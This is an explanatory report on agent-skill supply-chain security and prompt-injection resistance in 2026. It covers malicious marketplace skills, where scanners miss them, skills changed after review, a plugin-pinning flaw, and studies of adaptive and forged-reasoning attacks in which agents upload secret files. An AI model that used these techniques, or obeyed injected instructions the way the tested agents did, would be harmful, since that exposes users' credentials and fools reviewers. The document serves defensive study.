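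## Marketplaces, scanners and pinned versions, 2026

A marketplace can check a skill once for everyone who installs it, which should work better than leaving each user to read the files. ClawHub, the public marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw, was doing little checking when attackers began using it to distribute malware in early 2026.

### The February campaign on ClawHub

On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through about 70 antivirus engines, had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills by then. A single ClawHub account had published 314 malicious skills, described as tools for ordinary tasks such as tracking finances or analysing social media.

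One of the malicious skills, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions told the user to download and run an outside program before using the skill. On a Mac, the program was an infostealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Many legitimate skills also require some setup, so the request did not look odd. VirusTotal distinguished malicious skills from a larger number of carelessly written ones, whose authors had, for example, left passwords in the code or requested more permissions than the skills needed.

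Other companies also counted malicious skills from the same campaign, which the security firm Koi named ClawHavoc. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the number to 824. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco estimated in March that the campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of the marketplace.

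ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports that OpenClaw responded by working with VirusTotal. By the end of May, ClawHub had an automated review that a skill must pass before it appears in the catalogue. Three scanners examine the skill, then a language model uses their results and information about the skill's origin to classify it as clean, suspicious or malicious. The designers have proposed adding a digital signature as a last step but had not built it by then. According to the security company Penligent, OpenClaw warned that a VirusTotal scan cannot catch every abuse written in natural language.

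Malicious skills kept turning up. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described several in June, including two that delivered infostealers to Macs. In November, the security company Acronis counted over 575 that delivered malware to Windows and macOS (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*). Some of these may date from the first campaign, and neither report shows how many skills the new review had rejected.

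### How many malicious skills there are

Published counts range from 76 to several thousand, mainly because the researchers looked in different places and meant different things by "malicious".

The strictest definition comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills in January from two registries that index GitHub. A skill counted as malicious only if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or running hidden code, and its construction indicated intent rather than a mistake. The researchers narrowed the collection in three steps:

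1. Pattern matching and a language model searched the code and instructions for signs of known attacks, which left 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its behaviour. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157.

The registries removed all 157 malicious skills. One actor had produced 54.1% of them, mostly by imitating well-known brands. The count is a minimum, because the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run, and a skill that did nothing malicious in its first minute would have looked harmless.

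Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, analysed 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed 76 malicious ones by hand. They counted copies published under new names separately and didn't have time to review everything their detectors had flagged, according to their technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

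The largest sample is from the antivirus company ESET. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that ESET examined about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and judged 25,000 suspicious and over 3,000 malicious.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, reports by far the highest share of malicious skills. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills submitted to it, and its automated pipeline flagged 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. Its definition of malicious is broader than that of Liu and colleagues. It includes proofs of concept with harmless or unfinished payloads, and a skill that only makes the agent report false malaria statistics. People also have more reason to submit a skill that worries them, so the sample probably contains a higher proportion of malicious skills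 than a marketplace does.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Two researchers, after running the skill |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Researchers, after a scanner's alarm |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's language model |
| Expert Insights, for ESET | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% | ESET |
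| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% | VirusTotal's automated pipeline |

Koc and colleagues took their snapshot of ClawHub on 31 May, when the marketplace was many times larger than in March. The drop from Cisco's March figure of one fifth to 0.3% probably reflects both removals and this growth.

Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* reports that ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000 from March to May. This fivefold rise mostly reflects more scanning. The number of skills ESET scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000 in the same period, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

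A few prolific publishers can shift any of these totals. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them (86.3%) used the same trick as the "Yahoo Finance" skill, requiring the user or agent to install a fake program first. The paper concludes that the collection reflects a few large campaigns and mostly conventional malware repackaged as skills.

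This and VirusTotal's October finding that 62% of the malicious skills it identified contain no malicious code can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A sentence telling someone to install a program is not code, so the 62% figure doesn't measure how many attacks work by language alone.

### What each kind of check can see

The three scanners on ClawHub look at different parts of a skill:

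| Scanner | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Skills flagged, of 67,453 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, compared with known malware, and the reputation of web addresses | Harmful instructions in ordinary prose | 5,225 |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords or dangerous commands | Whether the skill's purpose justifies the pattern | 4,434 |
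| SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | The meaning of the instructions and the capabilities the skill declares, partly with a language model | Known malware, and what happens when the skill runs | 32,856 |

The three scanners rarely agree. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one and just 468 by all three. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree mostly because they specialise. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged 14 of those but 75.3% of the skills with a suspicious verdict.

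SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, and it flagged all 14. That is too few to judge its accuracy, but the results don't suggest that it overlooks malicious skills.

SkillSpector also differs in that it flags skills that could do a lot of damage, whether or not anyone intends it. One skill on ClawHub copies meeting notes to local files using the user's login. It got the highest risk score and a clean verdict. Both were correct, because the skill could do a lot of damage but its description openly explains what it does.

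Static patterns are poor at detecting instructions in prose because an author can word the same instruction in countless ways. A model can recognise the intent behind unfamiliar wording. VirusTotal's model-based reviewer, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash in February, reads the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md, and summarises what it does, regardless of its stated purpose. It caught the "Yahoo Finance" skill that every antivirus engine had passed.

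However, such a reviewer may follow instructions in the text it checks, a risk that Greshake and colleagues raised about capable filters. One skill in VirusTotal's October collection ends with a note that claims an audit found the skill safe and asks automated reviewers to approve it. VirusTotal's pipeline still flagged the skill.

Attackers can also hide the text from reviewers. VirusTotal found instructions hidden in 90 of 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%), either far below the apparent end of the file, in comments that a web page does not display, or in invisible characters. It recommends reading the raw file and removing invisible characters before a scan. In most of the others, anyone who opened the files could have read the hostile part, though it might have looked routine.

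Checks on the publisher use other evidence, such as an account's history. They could have helped against the account with 314 malicious skills, once somebody had recognised the first few. ClawHub's language model classified 50 skills as malicious based on their origin, metadata and moderation history, although no scanner had flagged them. But Snyk's researchers observed that attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts. A signature would prove who published a skill and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the skill was safe. For example, a television-control skill published by a known OpenClaw maintainer also accepts commands through channels its description barely mentions, and ClawHub marked it suspicious.

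### Why most alarms are false

VirusTotal's results on ClawHub show how a scanner can be right about most skills and still wrong in most of its alarms. Here the registry's verdict serves as the correct answer:

| | Malicious | Clean or suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flagged it | 150 | 5,075 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal did not flag it | 56 | 62,172 | 62,228 |
| Total | 206 | 67,247 | 67,453 |

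VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious skills and 7.5% of the others. But there were over 300 times as many others, so only 150 of the 5,225 alarms (2.9%) were for malicious skills.

In general, let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and *f* the share of other skills that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

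*tp* / ( *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) )

Suppose a much better scanner flags 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. On ClawHub it would catch 204 of the 206 malicious skills and raise about 672 false alarms. The same scanner would perform very differently elsewhere:

| Where it runs | Share of skills that are malicious | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| The registries that Liu and colleagues studied | 0.16% | 14% |
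| ClawHub in May | 0.3% | 23% |
| Skills submitted to VirusTotal | 18.5% | 96% |

A scanner's benchmark score can overstate how reliable its alarms will be on a marketplace. BIV, from Wu and colleagues, compares a skill's behaviour with its description. In a test where 45% of the skills were malicious, 97% of its alarms were correct. On ClawHub, where malicious skills are much rarer, roughly one alarm in ten would be correct at the same error rates.

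These calculations treat the registry's verdict as the truth, but a language model produced that verdict using VirusTotal's results. They also count every alarm about a skill not marked malicious as false, which is harsh. Of those 5,075 alarms, 3,228 concerned skills that the registry marked as suspicious, some of which may have been worth reviewing. But the other 1,847 concerned skills that it marked as clean, more than 12 for each malicious skill caught.

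Checking in stages reduces the problem, because each stage leaves the next with a higher share of malicious skills. In the study by Liu and colleagues, confirmed malicious skills made up 0.16% of all skills, 3.7% of the 4,287 candidates, and 20.6% of the 762 that behaved suspiciously, which were few enough for the researchers to review by hand. But each stage also permanently discards some malicious skills.

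### Skills that changed after review

In a June 2026 test, the security firm AIR published a skill that was harmless when reviewed but told agents to consult material at an outside address. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then changed the outside material, so agents that used the skill received different instructions even though its files stayed the same.

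Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's public record on GitHub, including the request to add it and the review. The skill's files contained nothing hostile for the scanners to find. The agent fetched the instructions at a different time from the scan, and scanning again later would not help if the scanner reads only the skill's own files.

AIR, a firm that sells security products, says the skill reached 26,000 agents. The attack would work the same way with ten agents, but the number matters for judging how easily a stranger can get a skill widely used.

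Red Hat (2026) notes that plugins that connect to remote tool servers have the same gap, because a change on the server triggers no review or automated test of the plugin. A marketplace could refuse skills that load instructions from outside, but many legitimate skills refer to online documentation because it stays up to date.

Attackers have also changed the skills themselves. On 6 August, Zenity (2026), another security company, reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. The attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family had 1.7 million downloads. That number doesn't show how many people received a hostile version, because it may include downloads from before the change and repeat downloads by the same user.

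Zenity found the skills by running them in a contained environment, and on the same day launched a free service that does this. Running a skill can reveal behaviour that its text conceals, but only if that behaviour occurs during the test, so AIR's skill would have passed before the switch.

### What pinning promises

Pinning should protect people who installed one of the copied skills while it was still harmless. Git, which most projects use to store their versions, gives each version a 40-character hash computed from its contents and history. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin and record its hash. The agent should then install that version, even if the plugin's owner has since published another.

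On 17 September, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw affecting pinned plugins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never verified that the code they received matched it. Because Git accepts names chosen by a project's owner as well as hashes, an owner could make the request lead to different code. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the pin still appeared to work.

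The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its owner or by taking over an account. With automatic updates turned on, the user didn't need to click anything. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the state of the fixes four days after the disclosure:

| Agent | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed from version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed from version 0.146.0 |
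| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix to come, because the product has been discontinued |

Four competing products apparently all treated a request for the right version as proof that they had received it. To catch a mismatch, the harness only had to compare the hash of what it received with the expected hash. The models played no part in the flaw, so making them more cautious would not have prevented it.

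Pinning also promises less than users may expect, even when it works:

| Case | What changed after the review | Would a working pin have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The February campaign | Nothing, since the skills were hostile from the start | No |
| AIR's test | Material outside the skill | No |
| The copied skills | The skill's own code | Yes, until the user accepted the hostile update |
| Plugin4Shell | The code delivered under an unchanged pin | Yes, this is exactly what the pin should have stopped |

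A plugin pinned to its reviewed version misses later fixes, so someone has to decide when to update the pin. Cline's users faced the same difficulty over automatic updates.

### A common format for plugins

On 6 August, six weeks before Plugin4Shell was disclosed, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes it as a vendor-neutral specification for packaging skills and tool-server configurations into distributable plugin directories. A publisher can therefore prepare a plugin once for several agents.

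A common plugin format makes it easier to write one scanner for many products, but it also lets a hostile plugin reach the users of all of them. Part of a plugin's security depends on the programs that handle it. The marketplace has to establish who controls a publisher's name, and the harness has to verify that the files match the chosen version and enforce any limits on what the plugin may do. Plugin4Shell showed that specifying a version correctly gives little protection if the harness does not check the files against it. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot were among the products that did not make this check.

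### Which habits of package security carry over

ESET's Tony Anscombe compares public skills to open-source code "that does not benefit from community oversight", as quoted by Expert Insights. The comparison suits the scripts in a skill better than it suits the prose:

| Assumption about software packages | Does it hold for written instructions? |
|---|---|
| A hash identifies exactly what someone reviewed | Yes, but it covers only the files in the package |
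| A signature identifies the publisher | Yes, though an honest publisher can still lose an account |
| Scanners can recognise known malware | Only the program at the end of the chain, since rewording the instructions is almost free |
| The same version behaves in much the same way everywhere | No, the effect depends on the model, the harness and the other text in the context |
| A program can do only what its code specifies | No, the agent can devise steps that the author never wrote |

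The fourth assumption fails even when every check on the files works. In the AgentTrap tests, hostile skills succeeded far more often against Claude Haiku in Claude Code than under a minimal harness. A marketplace's test of a skill with one agent is therefore weak evidence of how other agents will respond to it. The user's model may also change while the skill stays pinned, because the model's vendor updates it separately.

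SkillSpector, BIV and VirusTotal's reviewer all scan the text of SKILL.md and catch some attacks, so Red Hat goes too far in calling that text the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. But none of them can guarantee that a skill they pass is harmless, whereas a harness that compares hashes can reliably reject altered files.

For now, ordinary package security still stops many attacks, because so many malicious skills ultimately rely on conventional malware. Antivirus software can recognise the malware, and a sandbox can limit what it steals. But if a skill instructs the agent to send a finished spreadsheet to one extra address, there is no malware to detect, and only the agent and its harness can refuse the instruction.

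## How well models resist injected instructions, October 2025 to December 2026

If no rule in the harness stops a hostile instruction, the outcome depends on whether the model follows it. Vendors have trained models to resist such instructions since OpenAI's instruction hierarchy of 2024, and in 2026 some reported attack success rates below 1%. A low rate is stronger evidence of resistance if the tester tried hard to make the attacks succeed.

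### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) attributes those low rates to weak tests, in which developers mostly used a fixed list of known attacks or standard automated attacks with little computing power.

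Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. The attacker tries a batch of texts on the defended model, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers did this in four ways:

- A program used the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text should help. This was unreliable.
- A language model learned to write attacks through reinforcement learning, with rewards for those that came closest.
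- Another language model kept varying the most successful attacks so far, in an automated search.
- More than 500 people wrote attacks by hand in an online competition.

Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal mainly with jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The table gives the best automated result for each defence:

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
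| Spotlighting | Sets trusted text apart with special markers | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
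| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a small secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 95% |

The difference between fixed attacks and automated search is clearest for MetaSecAlign, which had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The automated search reached 96% on the same benchmark. The result for Prompt Sandwiching confirms the doubts Debenedetti and colleagues had when they tested it on AgentDojo in 2024.

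MELON runs the model a second time, asking it only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection. The search found attacks that took effect only in the first run. It succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with information about how MELON worked.

Many of the successful attacks disguised the harmful action as a workplace rule or as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. A detector that blocked all such text would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. The issue title Khan used against Cline and the most effective hostile skills in AgentTrap took the same approach.

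On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke all of them. A defence that withstands a good automated test can therefore still fail against human attackers.

The researchers gave the attacker generous conditions, including unlimited computing power and, against the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. An attacker who plants one comment in a stranger's GitHub issue gets no such feedback, but can practise on their own copy of a product, as Khan did. The percentages come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences is a design like CaMeL, which restricts what a model can do even if it follows an injected instruction.

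StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier image-recognition research, training gave real protection only when new attacks were generated against the model as it learned. OpenAI later trained its models in a similar way.

### When style outweighs the role tag

The instruction hierarchy relies on role tags, which mark whether text comes from the user, a tool or another source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated whether models use these tags. A model might resist an injection because it registers the text as tool output, which should also work against new attacks. Or it might resist because it recognises a pattern from its training, such as a request to upload a password file, which would help less against unfamiliar attacks.

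To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values:

1. They took ordinary passages of web text that contained no instructions.
2. They made five copies of each passage and gave each copy a different tag: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, or tool output.
3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded its internal values at every token.
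4. They trained a probe to work out the tag from those values alone.

The five copies had identical wording, so the probe could not learn that users tend to ask questions or that reasoning has a characteristic tone. It could only learn what difference the tag made inside the model. For any token *t*, the probe then gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness":

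Userness(*t*) = P( user | *h*ₜ )

Here *h*ₜ stands for the model's internal values at that token.

They first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It contained a user's questions, the model's answers and the reasoning that the model had written before answering. The researchers kept the words the same and changed only the tags:

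| Tags on the conversation | Probability that the reasoning was the model's own |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags on everything | 85% |

In the last row, the reasoning scored as high as before, and its Userness was only 2%. If the tags had determined the result, the probability should have collapsed. The probe had learned from tags alone, yet it followed style when style and tags conflicted, so the model must represent "has this tag" and "sounds like this role" in much the same way.

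The same happened with text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output, the combination that matters most for agents. Ye and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 200 real conversations. Under a tool tag, the users' messages still had an average Userness of 76 to 88%, depending on the model. The probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

### From confusion to obedience

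Ye and colleagues tested whether a confused internal representation affects a model's behaviour. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5 with forged reasoning, text that imitates what a model writes to itself before it answers. In one test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. An ordinary injection in the page made the agent upload the file in 26% of attempts with gpt-oss-20b and in 0 to 2% with the other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%.

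In a separate test with harmful chat requests, forged arguments with absurd justifications worked about as often as those with plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Little else changed, so this is the best evidence that style causes the failure.

The researchers then tested ordinary injections without forged reasoning. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to send out a file, varying the formatting and the claimed source of the command. They hid the templates in randomly chosen web pages and asked an agent to summarise the pages. They measured the Userness of the command itself in 1,000 attempts and grouped the attempts by this score. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, rising almost steadily in between.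 Templates that claimed the command came from the user made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by Userness.

This last result is a correlation, so a template might raise the Userness score and also make the model more willing for an unrelated reason. Ye and colleagues found that the score still predicted success among templates that claimed the same role, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The probes also need access to a model's internal values, so the researchers could use them only on open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They leave larger models to future work.

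The experiments did not cover skills or instruction files. If the finding carries over to them, delivering AGENTS.md as tool output instead of a user message would make less difference than a harness developer would hope, because its text sounds like a user giving instructions either way. The probes also showed that the further text is from the start of the context, the less it registers as a system message, and inserting new system tags later did not change this.

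### Better results in newer models

The results for 2026 only partly fit the prediction by Ye and colleagues that vendors will keep training models to block one kind of attack while attackers find another. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, with a reward when its injections work. OpenAI uses these injections to train new models to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks.

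An early version of GPT-Red found a forged-reasoning attack much like the one Ye and colleagues used. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reports the share of GPT-Red's direct and indirect injections that fail. The table converts this to the share that succeed:

| Model | Published in 2026 | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
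|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | 0.01% | 2.87% |

The August figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, September's from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and October's from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. A system card is a vendor's report on a model's abilities and safety. Indirect attacks succeeded about 18 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, and nearly 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol. Although Astra and GPT-6 Sol share a version number, a developer who switches between them changes how well the agent resists injection.

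Anthropic's results vary even more with the setting. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of the attacks had succeeded, or 57.1% with additional safeguards outside the model.

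Browser agents were also easy to attack until recently. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's tests without safeguards, attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not on sale. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, and to zero across all 129 test environments when its extended reasoning was off. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Because the rate has reached zero, this test can no longer show whether a newer model has improved.

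Astra did worse in an outside test than in OpenAI's own. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the UK and US helped analyse one of these competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. In an estimated 8.5% of cases, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, though the two results may not be based on the same set of attacks.

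New releases don't improve in every respect. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it reported weaker resistance to jailbreaks and said it had adjusted the models' refusals, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Jailbreaks differ from injections, but vendors train against both in similar ways.

### How to read an attack success rate

A rate per attempt and a rate within 15 attempts can describe the same model and look very different. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

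1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For Opus 5, Anthropic reports 0.2% per attempt on the Gray Swan test. With 15 independent attempts, this would give

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding does not quite explain the difference, since even 0.15% per attempt would give 2.2%. The attempts are probably not independent, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 6% of the time in one scenario out of 30 and never in the rest. The average per attempt is then 0.2%, and the chance of a success within 15 attempts, averaged over all the scenarios, is 2.0%, as reported. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a very low average can hide a few weak spots where a patient attacker would usually succeed.

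Opus 4.6's computer-use results show this more strongly. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly include a success, yet about a fifth of the attacks never succeeded. More attempts help an attacker a lot in some situations and not at all in others.

A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might encounter, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger than this because somebody designed the scenarios rather than sampling them at random.

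A fixed test, in which the attacks cannot adapt to the model, measures how the model handles existing attacks. OpenAI used known injection attacks in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, and VentureBeat reports that it did so again in the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. The test of Astra on Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks is also fixed. People had adapted these attacks to other models, in competitions that ended months before Astra's release, and could not revise them when Astra resisted.

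GPT-Red can invent new attacks, which makes it a harder test than a fixed list. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the 0.21% partly measures how well Astra resists the kind of attack it was trained on. This may be one reason why Gray Swan's attacks succeeded more often. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time, but Gray Swan measured 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same Gray Swan test was three times as high, so some of the improvement does carry over to attacks by people.

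Astra's injection results do not include a test in which skilled people attack the finished system and keep revising their attacks. Such attacks defeated all 12 defences tested in 2025.

### Hostile data and hostile instructions

OpenAI does not mention hostile skills or instruction files in the prompt injection section of the GPT-6 Astra card. Another test in the card comes a little closer, although its instructions also came from a source the agent had no reason to obey. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

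Training a model to distrust commands in web pages does not protect it from hostile skills, and neither does filtering for those commands. A low attack success rate on hostile web pages therefore does not predict a low rate on hostile skills.

The same model can resist injected instructions in one test and follow them in another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding test but carried out 76.5% of the attacks that Zhu and colleagues divided among several skills. They had kept only attacks that had already worked once, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the browser test in May, but the Friendly Fire attack did in July.

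A vendor could use AgentTrap to measure both whether a model resists hostile skills and whether it has become too suspicious of harmless ones, because it includes both kinds. For instruction files, a test could check whether an agent still follows a colleague's rule about writing tests when the same file tells it to redirect its own network requests. The score would have to count both obeying hostile instructions and ignoring legitimate ones as mistakes.

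### Can training solve the problem?

In a December 2025 post about its browser agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. David C reached a similar conclusion that month in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the grounds that models don't reliably separate instructions from data.

Ye and colleagues give this argument some experimental support, at least for the open models they probed. They also predict that a model that resists uploads because they look dangerous must treat the user's own upload requests as suspect too, so that its judgement replaces the user's authority. They suggest that different training or model designs might separate roles properly and end the confusion. Attack success rates alone cannot show whether the improvement of 2026 came from better recognition of sources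 or from familiarity with more attacks, but OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate this by running role probes on their own models.

The opposing argument is that defences can be useful without being complete. Companies use email although some employees fall for phishing, because the losses are tolerable and other controls limit them. Tenet counted 2,388 organisations to which a stranger could send a false error report through Sentry. If each had an agent that read the report, the 85% success rate Tenet measured would mean about 2,030 compromised agents, while a 0.2% rate would mean about five. An attacker who has to send hundreds of reports for each success also gives defenders more chances to notice.

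This argument is strong for crude bulk attacks, which most attackers probably use. It is weaker for a careful attacker, partly because copies of a popular model are identical, unlike the employees targeted by phishing. Wording that reliably works on the model may work on thousands of agents in the same situation. The five compromised agents are therefore only an average, and many campaigns might compromise none while a few compromise hundreds.

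Some of the apparent disagreement is about wording. OpenAI's statement that nobody will fully solve prompt injection is consistent with its report that Astra resists 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's tests. The practical dispute is over how far a team can rely on such a figure, which depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. A failure rate of about 0.2% is acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters. In Cline's workflow, however, an agent that followed instructions in a single issue title could have caused a malicious release to go out to every user. The same rate would be too high for an agent with that much access, particularly when anyone can open another issue for free.

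## Permission prompts, sandboxes and what vendors count as a flaw, 2025 to 2026

A team that can't accept even a 0.2% failure rate has to limit what an agent can do after it has followed a hostile instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will get refunds by lying, so the employer's software caps how much each worker can refund.

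Filters don't usually catch such lies. In one attack from 2025, an email that read like a follow-up to a meeting claimed that the user's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked in 50% of tests.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI instead uses source-and-sink analysis, an older method from security engineering. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so the designer lists the sources and sinks, then blocks each dangerous connection between them or requires the user to confirm it.

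ChatGPT's Safe Url feature works this way. It is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to find another way.

The same analysis for the online shop's agent might begin like this:

| Source | Sink | What could break the connection |
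|---|---|---|
| The customer's issue report | Sending an email | Showing the developer the recipient and the text |
| Error messages from outside packages | Running a command that uses the network | A sandbox without network access |
| Either of these | Editing AGENTS.md or a settings file | Making these files read-only for the agent |

The harness will load an edited project file in the next session, so the sink in the third row becomes a new source. This is easy to overlook because editing the file sends nothing out.

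This is simpler than CaMeL or FIDES because the harness doesn't have to label every value. It is also less precise, and any sink the designer forgot is unprotected.

### How carefully people read prompts

The oldest control is to ask the user before each risky action. This stops an action if the harness asks and the user recognises the danger. Harnesses don't always ask, as TrustProbe showed with 31 vulnerabilities that remained under the strictest unattended settings.

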